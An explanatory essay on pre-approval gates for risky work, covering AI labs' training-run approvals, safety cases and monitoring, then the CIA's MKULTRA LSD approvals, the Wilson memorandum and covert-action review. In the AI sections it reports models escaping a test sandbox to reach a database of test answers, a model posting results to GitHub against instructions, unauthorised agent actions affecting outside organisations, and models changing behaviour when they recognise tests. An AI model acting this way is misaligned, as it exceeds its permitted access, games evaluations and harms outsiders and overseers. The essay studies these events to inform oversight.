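# Pre-approval gates for high-risk experiments: whether formal authorisation rules hold under pressure to move fast

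## What a pre-approval gate is and what it is made of

A pre-approval gate is a rule that work may not start, or move to its next stage, until a named authority has approved it. Governments and companies use gates for work that could injure people, must stay secret, or can't be undone once it has begun. Rocket launches and some experiments on dangerous pathogens need a regulator's consent beforehand. Since 2023, developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, have written their own gates. People whose work is held up by a gate are usually in a hurry, often for reasons they think are good, and whether they still follow the rule under that pressure is an open question.

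A gate has five parts. The trigger defines which work needs approval. The approver is the person or body whose authorisation the rule requires. The approver needs evidence, which may be a signed form or a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). The default determines whether the work waits or goes ahead if nobody decides. Enforcement consists of records of who approved what, audits that compare those records with the work people did, and sanctions for anyone who bypassed the rule.

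### One request, start to finish

Suppose an AI laboratory requires its chief safety officer to approve a safety case before any large training run in which a model uses tools can start. A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model, and it counts as large if it uses more than a fixed amount of computing power. A team wants to start such a run on Monday. Nobody on the team intends to break the rule, but they have booked the computers for three weeks, and a rival is about to release a competing product.

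If a trigger depends on the size of a training run, a team can avoid it without misreporting anything by splitting a run that exceeds the limit into two that don't. A trigger that depends on ability has a different weakness, because somebody has to measure the ability first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the company defined in advance. At the "High" level, OpenAI would not deploy a model until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Only at the "Critical" level did the framework also require safeguards during development, so whether a training run fell under that requirement depended on how the company classified the model. A Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders to base common thresholds on perplexity,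 a measure of how well a model predicts the next stretch of a text, together with other evaluations. A model could become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same, because, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded, the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. He also conceded that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values.

Suppose the team files a request while the chief safety officer is travelling. The rule allows her deputy to decide, but the deputy reports to the head of research, who wants the run. In other organisations, the safety staff advise and somebody else decides. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, and the company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar arrangement at Amazon,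 where several senior people review the results, but found no clear mention of people whose task is to advise and challenge management. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed something stricter for runs of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model acts and earns rewards for results. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review the safety case and each could veto the run. A sponsor could then no longer get approval by choosing the most willing reviewer.

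The figures in the safety case are correct, but they come from tests of last month's model, since the new one does not exist yet, and the case names no result that would count as a failure. Even a more careful team could not test a model in every situation it might meet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers therefore rely on proxies, and that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. In one study, OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly the habit of reasoning about what a test is meant to measure, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Test results can make a model look better or worse than it is in real use, so an approver cannot correct for the error by marking every score down. The approver can, however, fix the pass mark before anyone sees the results, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke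 and colleagues, 2026) recommends, on the model of medical trials. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports.

An approval rule needs to state in advance what happens if nobody answers a request by the deadline. If it has no default, the team lead can read silence as consent, and has more reason to do so each day the booked computers sit idle. If the rule makes the work wait, the team can start a "preparatory" phase and ask for retroactive approval, when refusal would mean throwing results away. The head of the company can also grant a waiver exempting the project from the rule. OpenAI has adopted a default in favour of stopping, but only for alarms during a run already under way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major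 frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an expectation that staff pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. OpenAI's September proposal adds an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Six months later, an auditor samples the laboratory's approved requests and finds each one in order. She never receives the list of runs the computers executed, so her sample cannot include the split run, which needed no request. The team lead, whose model was ready on time, gets a promotion. OpenAI's proposal is aimed at this incentive. It would make the managers in charge of a run answerable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and count both in their performance reviews, IT之家 reports. It also recommends storing transcripts of AI agents (models that carry out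 tasks on their own) in a form nobody can alter later. The threshold proposal that InfoCom describes would require companies to prove their safeguards before each new capability level, but leaves open how anyone would enforce this.

### Gates, monitoring and inquiries

A pre-approval gate applies before the work starts, monitoring takes place while it runs, and an inquiry examines it afterwards. People confuse them because all three can lead to a halt, but they differ in who has to make the case. At a gate, the sponsors have to show why the work may begin, whereas a monitor has to find a reason to interrupt work on which people have already spent money and staked their reputations.

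In OpenAI's monitoring system of August 2026, for example, automated classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can see. According to Help Net Security, this takes extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored model uses. An example of an inquiry is the broad review of past model activity mentioned in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), during which OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Such a review can tell the victims and improve the next rule, but it comes too late to prevent the actions it finds.

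People who monitor a system may also understand what they see too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. They argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

A gate can miss risks because it depends on what people know before the work begins. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that OpenAI had given to some of its staff. Their use of it exposed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. An approver who relied on the old evaluations would have had no warning of those failures. OpenAI concluded that the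 episode reinforced the value of deploying models step by step and learning from each step. One can also conclude that the evaluations tested too little, and that trial use needs tight limits because that is when unexpected failures appear. Either way, a gate does not replace monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes both a safety review before a model may advance to the next stage and monitoring as a separate layer of protection.

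Under the same distinction, OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were responses rather than gates, because they followed incidents that monitors or investigators had found. Restarting after a pause passes through a gate only if somebody has the power to refuse the restart.

### Where an AI developer can place a gate

For most products, the natural place for a gate is just before public release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* uses the hypothetical example of General Motors letting its staff drive souped-up trucks in a closed arena, where the drivers may hurt themselves but nobody outside is at risk. Testing an AI model with tools, however, can put outsiders at risk. A language model on its own only produces text, but once engineers connect it to a command line, a browser or a set of passwords, a computer carries out that text as instructions.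 If the barrier around the test has a hole, those instructions can reach machines that belong to other people.

Transformer reports two cases from July 2026, both involving models that had never been available to the public. In one, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into a database that held answers to the test. The database belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* recounts the other case, in which a model published results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, despite instructions to use only Slack, an internal messaging service. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the danger to that of a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and killing people who were never passengers. In August, OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

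A developer can therefore place a gate at four points, and the approver knows different things at each.

Before a training run, the approver has to judge a model that does not exist yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how governments could introduce a gate at this stage gradually. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run. Notification alone is not a gate, because the company can start the run even if the government objects. Later, companies would also have to submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected capabilities, its security and the plans for testing it, and eventually particular runs might need a regulator's approval. There is time for an assessment because such runs are expensive and companies plan them at length.

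An evaluation run gives a model tasks so that its developers can measure what it can do or how it behaves. People easily forget that it may need approval too, because it looks like a precaution. Testers often use versions without the public product's guardrails so that they can see the full extent of a model's abilities, and the versions that broke into Hugging Face had no such guardrails. The other gates get much of their evidence from evaluations, so whoever approves an evaluation must decide without that evidence and rely on the strength of the containment.

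Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems before, or without, public release. It may have no launch day to prompt a review. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that it differs from external release because the model may run in a different configuration, with privileged access, on high-stakes work, and no outsider sees it. If a system can call on other systems, change the code they depend on and launch training runs, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk, so approval for the first use covers much less than it appears to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that far less is known about how developers make decisions on internal deployment than on external releases, and cites researchers who suspect that internal rules for these decisions may be largely absent.

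Public release is the most visible of the four points, since outsiders can see the date and often some of the test results. Amazon's policy has senior leaders review the safeguards at this point as part of a go/no-go decision. But a release gate comes too late to prevent harm in the laboratory. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. An earlier gate has the opposite gap. OpenAI's September guidelines cover RL training but, as The Indian Express notes, not internal or external deployment.

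### How to tell whether a gate held

The invented laboratory had a complete file even though its run was never reviewed, so a complete file is weak evidence that a gate works. A better test is whether the gate stopped or changed work that its sponsors wanted to continue. Stopping a project that its own team had lost interest in does not count, and neither does a delay caused by a computer breakdown. If the approver makes the team cut off internet access before the run goes ahead, the gate has worked, even though the file shows only another approval.

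Rosenbacke and colleagues set a similar standard. They treat a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. The test is necessary because organisations can adopt procedures that make them look legitimate and carry on as before. They would rather count decisions that changed after a challenge than count stops, since frequent stops may mean either that a supervisor is watchful or that careless requests keep arriving. Their paper is a proposal and does not measure how existing gates perform.

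The test is hard to apply because the record is skewed towards failures. When a gate fails and someone gets hurt, investigators take statements and open files. Much of what the public knows about the CIA's secret dosing of the scientist Frank Olson with LSD in 1953 came out because he died. There is often no document when an approver informally tells a team that she would never sign something and the team drops it.

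The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), the American court that rules in secret on government requests for surveillance, offers a rare look at this hidden part. Its judges usually make their doubts known before the government submits a final application. FISC's *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013) explains that a staff attorney tells the government what the judge is inclined to do. The government may then supply more information, submit a final application, sometimes with amendments, or withhold the application altogether. The court's approval rate, which the law and national security site Lawfare puts at over 99 per cent, leaves out both the changes and the withdrawals. When FISC began to count the changes, it reported that 24.4 per cent of the matters submitted between July and September 2013 had changed substantively as a result of its questions or actions.

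That figure rules out the simplest reading of the 99 per cent, but it does not show that the court was strict. It covers three months, and the court compiled it while Congress was asking about its independence. A "substantive change" could be a narrower power to spy or just fuller information supporting the same power, and only the first clearly meets the test.

The record can also err in the other direction, because organisations like to publicise restraint. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has cited its own training pause as a safety decision that put it at a competitive disadvantage. Inquiries uncover failures and companies announce their sacrifices, but routine refusals go unpublished. Documented cases can therefore show how gates fail and what made some of them hold, but not how often gates fail.

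## Who signs: the CIA's LSD experiments, 1953 to 1964

When CIA officers put LSD into Frank Olson's drink in November 1953, the agency already had a rule about who could approve the drug's use. The officers got approval from someone the rule did not authorise. Secret tests on other people continued for almost another decade, with less and less explicit approval. Officials treated one director's consent as binding on the next and took a failure to object as approval.

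Two investigations make it possible to follow these decisions closely. In 1963, the CIA's Inspector General, its internal investigator, examined the programme. He thought the subject so sensitive that he produced only one copy of his report, now public as the CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963). In 1975, a Senate committee under Frank Church questioned the people involved and read the agency's surviving papers. Its findings are in the Church Committee's *Testing and Use of Chemical and Biological Agents by the Intelligence Community*, also an appendix to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977).

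### The charter of April 1953

MKULTRA was the code name for research into drugs and other means of controlling human behaviour. Richard Helms, assistant to the head of the CIA's clandestine operations, proposed it on 3 April 1953, and the director, Allen Dulles, approved it ten days later. Under the plan, the agency's technical staff, later the Technical Services Division, would spend 6 per cent of its research budget without signing contracts. Helms argued that contracts would reveal the government's interest, and that scientists were reluctant to sign them because a connection with the work could ruin their reputations. The staff had already been writing contracts too vague for auditors to check, in order to hide the sponsor.

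The original waiver was fairly narrow. According to the charter papers, which the CIA attached to the inspection report, Helms kept the approval steps of the ordinary research programme. The research director and the research chairman still had to agree to each project before anyone spent money, and a memorandum of 21 April set out a form for both to sign. MKULTRA therefore began with some form of approval gate, but no doctor or lawyer had to sign, and the research director, whose signature released funds, headed the technical staff who wanted the work.

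By 1963, the Inspector General found, MKULTRA was running without the normal procedures for project approval, funding and accounting, and its share of the research budget had risen to 20 per cent. The division's managers had used the charter to take up work on radiation, electroshock, handwriting analysis and paramilitary devices. He thought some of these projects were not sensitive enough to need a waiver.

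The Church Committee quotes the head of the CIA's Audit Branch, who believed that MKULTRA had often served as a "device to escape normal administrative controls" for research that was not especially sensitive, and had allowed "gross administrative failures". Because the division had not reserved the right to inspect contractors' books, the agency could not verify how one contractor had used its grants. Another firm had spent money on purposes its grants did not cover.

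From findings like these, the Committee concluded that the waivers had given the most sensitive projects looser controls than the agency's normal work. The need for secrecy explains why the CIA kept its name off contracts, but not why it let sponsors approve their own experiments. The Committee argued that the agency should have waived only rules that endangered security. The audit chief wanted the CIA's deputy director to decide personally on each waiver.

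### Two instructions on LSD

In May 1953, Helms told a staff meeting that LSD was "dynamite" and that he wanted to know whenever anyone intended to use it. The head of the technical staff was in the room. Frank Wisner, who ran clandestine operations as Deputy Director for Plans, also sent the technical staff a memorandum requiring his personal approval for any use of the drug.

Helms had asked only for notice, but Wisner had set up a pre-approval gate. It was a good one in that the rule was clear, with every use of LSD needing approval whatever the dose and whoever the subject, and the approver ranked above the unit that wanted to run the experiments. Its weakness was enforcement, because Wisner would learn of a planned use only if the technical staff told him.

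### Nine days in November

Sidney Gottlieb, who headed the technical staff's chemical division, wanted to see how scientists at a working meeting would react to LSD if they did not know they had taken it. He got approval from his immediate supervisor, who had no power to give it because Wisner had reserved that approval for himself. Neither Wisner nor the head of the technical staff authorised the experiment.

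Ten scientists met on 18 November at a cabin on Deep Creek Lake in Maryland. Three came from the CIA and seven from a division of the Army's biological centre at Camp Detrick that also did research for the agency. A CIA official later claimed that the Detrick scientists had agreed in advance that an "unwitting" experiment, one its subjects do not know about, would be desirable. Vincent Ruwet, Olson's superior, remembered no such discussion and was sure his colleagues would have objected strenuously.

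After dinner on 19 November, the scientists drank Cointreau that Gottlieb's colleague Robert Lashbrook had laced with LSD. All the Detrick scientists received the drug except one who did not drink and one who had a heart condition. Olson, an expert on airborne microbes, consumed about 70 micrograms. Some twenty minutes after they finished their glasses, Gottlieb told the group what they had drunk.

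On the following Monday, Olson was waiting for Ruwet at half past seven in the morning, apparently in a serious depression. By Tuesday, the two men had decided that he needed a doctor. Ruwet and Lashbrook took him to New York to see Harold Abramson, an allergist and immunologist with no degree in psychiatry, because he was the nearest physician with both LSD experience and a CIA clearance. Olson flew back to Washington on Thursday to spend Thanksgiving with his family, but told Ruwet on the way from the airport that he was afraid to face them, and returned to New York with Lashbrook the same day. On Friday, they agreed with Abramson that Olson should receive regular psychiatric care at an institution closer to his home. Olson and Lashbrook could not get a flight that night, so they took a room on the tenth floor of the Statler Hotel.

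The Committee dates Olson's death to 27 November in its summary and to early on 28 November in its detailed account. Lashbrook said that a crash of glass woke him at about 2.30 that morning, and that he found Olson had gone through the closed window. Nobody else was in the room, so the account of the fall depends on Lashbrook's word. He telephoned Gottlieb before he called the hotel desk. He told the police that he did not know why Olson had killed himself, but that Olson had suffered from ulcers. The agency helped the family obtain death benefits but did not tell them about the LSD. The family later engaged a forensic pathologist to investigate the death, according to the CIA's *SSCI Release of Declassified Transcripts of Sidney Gottlieb Testimony*.

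Within days, officials were trying to establish where the agency's LSD was. An internal CIA note of 1 December, *Conversation with Dr. Willis Gibbons of TSS re Olson Case* (1953), places all of it in a safe to which only Gibbons, of the technical staff, had the combination. The note also repeats that any use needed the approval of the Deputy Director for Plans. It is unclear whether Gibbons had kept the drug there before the experiment. But the safe did not hold all of the agency's LSD. The staff were preparing cables to find out who held supplies in Atsugi and Manila, and George White, a Bureau of Narcotics officer in New York, had some from the CIA. Wisner could hardly control every use of the drug when the agency did not know who had it.

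### Letters that were not reprimands

The CIA's General Counsel complained of the technical staff's "very casual attitude" and called the failure to take reasonable precautions "culpable negligence". On 12 February 1954, Dulles addressed critical letters to Gottlieb and the supervisor who had approved the experiment. A messenger took the letters to the two men, who read them and gave them back. Dulles's deputy instructed Helms to tell them that "These are not reprimands" and that nothing would go into their personnel files.

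In the passages the Committee quotes, Dulles objected to the lack of medical safeguards and of regard for the subject's rights, but did not mention that Wisner had not approved the experiment. He criticised the supervisor for poor judgement in "authorizing" the use of the drug, as though the decision had been the supervisor's to make.

On the day Dulles wrote his letters, the Inspector General reviewed a report on another part of MKULTRA, Subproject 3. The same officers stated in the report that one purpose was to observe unwitting people under questioning after they had received a drug. The Committee found no evidence that anyone ended the subproject, and some evidence that it continued until 1963. Its starting date is uncertain. The Inspector General put it in 1955, but the papers of February 1954 already mention the subproject. The CIA told the Committee that the work began in 1953 and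 included Olson's experiment.

Undercover officers of the Bureau of Narcotics ran these tests for the CIA. An officer might get talking to a stranger in a bar, invite him to an apartment the CIA paid for, and slip the drug into his food or drink, sometimes while CIA staff watched through a one-way mirror. Turner told the Senate that the apartments were in San Francisco and New York (*Statement of Admiral Stansfield Turner, Director of Central Intelligence*, 1977). No doctor examined the subjects beforehand or was present during the test. Several fell ill for hours or days, and at least one went to hospital. At Deep Creek Lake, the CIA officers had at least left out a man with a heart condition and told the others what they had taken.

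At the 1977 hearing, a senator asked Turner how the tests could have continued under officers whom the director had just criticised for the same practice. Turner answered that he really couldn't explain it, according to the transcript on the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy's website. One likely reason is that the officers had faced so few consequences for bypassing Wisner. By 1963, Gottlieb was deputy head of the technical division, and he later ran it. The Committee could see no effect of Olson's death on the careers of those involved, and argued that the lack of clear and immediate punishment must have weakened the agency's other instructions too.

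### Approval without a signature

Dulles had approved MKULTRA as a whole, but nobody can say who approved the individual tests on unwitting people. The CIA's Inspector General found in 1963 that the division kept no records of how it planned and approved these tests. Only two people in the division knew the whole programme, and they had written little of it down. The division released drugs to the Bureau's men for whatever tests they thought "desirable and feasible", and the agent who handled a subject worked alone. Division officials told the inspectors that responsibility for the tests passed to the Bureau, yet they expected the Bureau's chief to deny knowing about them.

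Before each test, the programme's officers did weigh the risk that a doctor treating a sick subject might correctly identify the cause and expose the programme. They told the inspectors that this risk was a governing factor in the decision to go ahead.

The agency had stricter rules for using such drugs in operations. An instruction of July 1960, which replaced one from 1952, required the Deputy Director for Plans to approve each use in writing. Only the chief or deputy chief of a division or staff could sign a request. The technical division had to record who received each batch, and officers had to return unused drugs, so that nobody could build up a private stock. In a 1960 study, Gottlieb counted only nine operations with disabling drugs in eight years, compared with about a hundred with harassment materials, which the rule did not cover.

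The number was low partly because the drugs were unreliable and some officers refused on moral grounds to use them. But Gottlieb also reported that the controls had left officers with little hope of getting approval for routine cases, which suggests that the rule did restrain them. An officer needed a senior official's signature to drug a foreign target, but an agent could drug a stranger in San Francisco without one because the CIA classed his work as research.

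In 1961, John McCone succeeded Dulles as director. The Church Committee found no evidence that anyone told him the details of the unwitting tests and asked him whether they should continue. His executive assistant, Walter Elder, supposed that officials had considered the tests an area of "continuing approval" because a previous director had approved them. An assistant to Gottlieb remembered yearly briefings on MKULTRA for the director. McCone did not know whether he had ever discussed the tests, but testified that nobody had described them in a way that "would have turned on all the lights". These two accounts may both be accurate, since a briefing on a large research programme can easily omit one subproject. The Committee thought that carrying approval over from one director to the next was especially unsuitable for secret work. A new director will eventually learn of an open project and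 can question it, but he depends on his subordinates to tell him that a secret one exists.

In the spring of 1963, an inspector named John Vance came across the tests by accident during a survey. The Inspector General's 1957 survey of the division had missed them, and the General Counsel, who had been so critical after Olson's death, did not hear of them until the 1970s. Helms, by then Deputy Director for Plans, agreed that McCone, the director, should know. In May, Helms told the Inspector General that he had briefed McCone, who "indicated no disagreement and therefore the 'testing' will continue". Helms was not sure that the deputy director, General Carter, needed to be told.

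This approval was retroactive. The tests had been going on for at least eight years, and the approval rested entirely on Helms's account of a conversation in which he chose what to tell McCone and then interpreted McCone's silence. If the tests had gone wrong, Helms could have claimed that the director had authorised them, and McCone could have replied that he had never said yes. Elder testified that such approvals were not uncommon. He said they were more likely for more sensitive projects, because officials wanted to keep the written record to a minimum.

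### When silence came to mean no

In July 1963, the Inspector General recommended ending the tests on unwitting Americans, and the agency suspended them. He also proposed that the division test its materials only in accredited research institutions, write a yearly review of each project with a recommendation to continue or stop, and obtain written approval for any change in the programme's scope. The Deputy Director for Plans would have to confirm twice a year that he had personally reviewed the programme.

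The Inspector General's main concern was the agency's safety. He feared that the tests would become public, and he suggested that undercover agents abroad might be better placed than narcotics officers to carry out realistic ones. His motive matters less to the question of who signs than the effect of the suspension. From that summer, tests that had continued unless somebody stopped them could resume only if somebody decided that they should.

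Helms tried three times to get such a decision. In December 1963, he wrote to Carter that realistic tests required unwitting subjects. In June 1964, he raised the matter again in a memorandum to the director. Carter, then acting director, approved several other changes to MKULTRA but added by hand that unwitting testing would need "a separate decision". In November, Helms warned McCone of Soviet activity and asked him either to resume the tests or to cancel them for good, while conceding that "we have no answer to the moral issue". McCone did neither and, according to Elder, was not inclined to authorise a resumption.

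In 1964 McCone acted much as he had in May 1963, making no decision. The tests had continued the first time but now stayed suspended, partly because the default had changed. The Inspector General, Carter and another senior official, the Executive Director-Comptroller, also now knew about the tests and opposed them, and Helms could no longer settle the matter in a private conversation. Even so, the opponents never had to persuade McCone to ban the tests, because Helms needed somebody to sign for them and for more than a year could not persuade anyone to do so.

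The Committee noted that even after the suspension, the CIA could not be certain that the Bureau's agents had stopped, because they worked at arm's length from the agency.

### The case for the tests

The people who ran MKULTRA believed they were in a race with the Soviet Union. The CIA had reports that the Soviets were working hard to produce LSD and had tried to buy up the world's supply. One officer recalled that he and his colleagues "were literally terrified" of what the drug could do in the wrong hands. In 1952, the chief of the agency's medical staff wrote that evidence of communist interrogation methods forced the CIA into a more aggressive role. But in the same memorandum he called for strict control, because unscrupulous people could wreak havoc with such techniques.

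Helms also argued that hospital volunteers do not behave like the targets of an operation, because they know that they have taken something and that a doctor is at hand. He warned that testing only such people would give the agency a "false sense of accomplishment and readiness".

The Inspector General thought rival services were active and highly proficient in the field, and he accepted that unwitting tests were important for developing some of the drugs. But the tests he found could not deliver what Helms wanted. The narcotics agents had no scientific training and seldom saw a subject after the first few hours, so they could learn little beyond how to slip someone a drug and what its first effects looked like. In 1960, the agency had no effective knockout pill or truth serum. By 1963 little had changed, except that drugs had a supporting role in interrogation. The Inspector General expected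 ending the tests to do the programme some harm but could not estimate how much. The National Security Archive's *LSD, Assassination Plots, Domestic Spying Highlights of Sidney Gottlieb Depositions* (2025) has a similar verdict in its headline, that LSD tests and operations were "Probably Not a High Pay-off Program".

The argument from Soviet competition was also weak because the CIA had not systematically studied how rival services used such drugs. In 1960, Gottlieb recommended that the agency's counterintelligence staff study the evidence, but by 1963, after the CIA had been drugging people for ten years, nobody had done so.

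Gottlieb also defended himself by testifying that he and his colleagues had taken LSD many times and thought it "a fairly benign substance". Yet the technical staff had received a report by a researcher, Henry Beecher, about a physician in Geneva who took LSD in an experiment, became severely depressed and killed herself three weeks later. Beecher concluded that researchers should avoid subjects with a history of depression. Gottlieb said he did not recall the report. In any case, Wisner's rule made no exception for uses that the experimenter considered harmless.

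Gottlieb also could not remember Helms's meeting or Wisner's memorandum. This is possible, since he was testifying 22 years later and the Committee places only the head of the technical staff at the meeting. But according to the CIA's own investigation, officers of the division had received both the oral instruction and the memorandum. If neither reached Gottlieb, who planned the experiment, the approval gate had failed before he did anything.

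### Missing records and eleven grams of toxin

The agency's secrecy about Olson's death also misled people who had to approve other experiments. In October 1959, an Army intelligence study recommended LSD for interrogations of unwitting subjects, partly because researchers had not found "a single case of residual ill effect". Its writers apparently did not know how Olson had died, although he had worked for the Army. The Army had its own written rule on human experiments, dating back to the Wilson memorandum of 1953, but anyone who signed under that rule would have judged the risk without knowing about the CIA's worst case. Army teams later used LSD to interrogate 16 or 17 people in Europe and the Far East.

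In January 1973, Gottlieb had the MKULTRA files destroyed on Helms's orders. Both men were about to retire, and Helms later said he wanted to spare outside collaborators questions and embarrassment. He waived a CIA regulation that required staff to keep enough records for strangers to reconstruct the complete story years later. One of Gottlieb's assistants protested. The agency had spent millions of dollars on the research, and without the files it could hardly reconstruct the results. It also lost the means to find the people it had drugged and offer them medical help.

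Seven boxes survived because a budget office had sent them to a records centre in 1970. They contained mostly financial papers on 149 subprojects. Turner reported that six of these subprojects had involved tests on unwitting subjects, and that up to 19 others may have. He also pointed out that the destruction of files probably did not account for all the gaps, since the division had not recorded its approvals.

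In a second case from the same division, staff did not follow an order that was never put in writing. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the ban to toxins the following February. Helms told Gottlieb and another senior officer to give up whatever the Army was holding for the CIA at Fort Detrick, and Gottlieb passed the order on to a scientist, Nathan Gordon. Gordon and his subordinates nevertheless acquired about 11 grams of shellfish poison and stored it in a little-used CIA laboratory, where it remained undetected for five years. Gordon's defence was that he had never received written instructions forbidding him to keep it.

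The Church Committee thought a written order might have prevented this. It also noted that Wisner had put his LSD rule in writing, to no effect. With a written order, Gordon would not have had his excuse, but someone would still have had to check what was in storage. An inspector would have had no list to check against, because the CIA kept no written record of the toxins and germs it received from the Army.

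## Approval rules for secret work: the Wilson memorandum and presidential findings

Nine months before Frank Olson's death, the US Defense Department adopted a rule on human experiments that was much more detailed than Wisner's. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, signed it on 26 February 1953 and classified it Top Secret, so an officer without clearance could break the rule without knowing it existed.

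The senior officials who had to approve the CIA's covert operations abroad knew the rules, but they relied on the agency to tell them which operations needed approval. In 1985, the President's staff went further and obtained his approval for an arms shipment after the missiles had arrived.

### A Top Secret rule on consent

The Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953), usually called the Wilson memorandum, covered research on defences against atomic, biological and chemical weapons. It adopted the Nuremberg Code, the principles for human experiments that American judges set out in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors. Researchers had to tell each volunteer the purpose, length and method of the experiment and any hazards they could reasonably expect. The volunteer then had to sign a consent form before a witness. He could end the experiment if he felt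 unable to go on. Researchers could not begin if they had reason to expect death or disabling injury.

The memorandum also required the Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force to approve each experiment and its leader in writing beforehand, and to inform the Secretary of Defense. The approver therefore ranked far above the researchers, and the rule made no exception for urgent work or small doses. But a request had to give only the nature and purpose of the experiment and the name of its leader, so a Secretary could approve it without seeing the consent form or any estimate of the risk. Wilson made the three Secretaries responsible for compliance but provided for no inspections or penalties.

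He addressed the memorandum to those three men and sent copies to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Research and Development Board. It made everyone who started, directed or took part in an experiment personally responsible for the quality of the subject's consent, but the people who would do this work were not on the distribution list. The services could pass on the requirements in their own orders, as the Army did, but whether a scientist knew the rule depended on how widely those orders were distributed. The department did not declassify the original until August 1975, so before then a soldier who had not been asked for consent could hardly complain that his superiors had broken the rule.

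### What counted as research at the bomb tests

In January 1994, President Clinton appointed fourteen private citizens to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate reports that the government had funded unethical experiments decades earlier. The Committee concluded in 1995 that agencies with rules on consent had generally not taken effective steps to carry them out.

More than 200,000 people were present at the tests. *The Bomb Tests*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, identifies six activities there that people would now consider research on human subjects, with probably no more than 3,000 subjects in all. Officials at the time clearly treated only two of them as human research: experiments on officers who had volunteered to experience the effects of an explosion, and studies of temporary blindness from the flash. Wilson's rule applied when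 someone proposed an experiment, so an officer who regarded measurements on soldiers as part of a training exercise had no reason to send his Secretary a proposal. Whether work went for approval therefore depended heavily on what people called it, though this does not show that anyone broke the rule in the other four cases, since some of the work began before 1953.

The tests had a separate gate for radiation doses, but the military persuaded the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the Nevada site, not to enforce it. The Commission limited its own workers to 3 roentgens of radiation in thirteen weeks and kept them seven miles from an explosion. In early 1952, the Defense Department wanted to station troops about four miles away. Shields Warren, the head of the Commission's biology and medicine division, opposed this on safety grounds, but the Commission's chairman told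 the department that the Commission "would enter no objection" if the troops took proper precautions. For the next exercise, in spring 1953, the Commission let the department take full responsibility for the troops' safety and asked for a copy of the safety plan to see how far the exercise exceeded the Commission's limits.

The new limits were 6 roentgens for ordinary troops and 10 for the officer volunteers. The volunteers' film badges recorded an average exposure of 14, and a Defense Department memo put the true dose higher. The officials largely achieved their main aim, preventing acute radiation sickness. Available records for all the tests indicate that only about 1,200 participants received more than 5 rem, the occupational limit of the 1990s. But those records have large gaps. At the 1953 series, only 2,282 of 17,062 participants are known to have had a badge.

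By the mid-1950s, the two agencies were routinely waiving the basic limits for particular activities. Thomas Shipman, who led the health division at the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in 1956 that he did not believe "overexposures are washed away by edict".

In 1952, the Navy considered spraying radioactive material on ships to make its exercises more realistic. Its Bureau of Medicine acknowledged the need for realism but refused to approve the plan because sailors might take the material into their bodies. The Bureau and Warren were under the same Cold War pressure, and both recognised the danger despite the secrecy. But the Bureau could withhold approval, whereas Warren's superiors could overrule him.

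### Which covert operations reached the White House

A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad in which a government hides its role. From December 1955, representatives of the President and the Secretaries of State and Defense had to coordinate such operations. They became known as the Special Group, and by the end of the 1950s they were reviewing and approving programmes that the CIA proposed. The group's later names included the 303 Committee and then the 40 Committee.

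The State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* explains that, at first, neither the CIA nor the Special Group set criteria for which projects the group should review. The CIA chose which projects to submit, partly because the group's members from other agencies often could not judge whether a project was feasible. Informal criteria developed later, including the risk of exposure, political sensitivity and cost, for which the CIA used a threshold of $25,000. The Church Committee estimated that the group and its successors had individually considered only 14 per cent of the several thousand projects since 1961.

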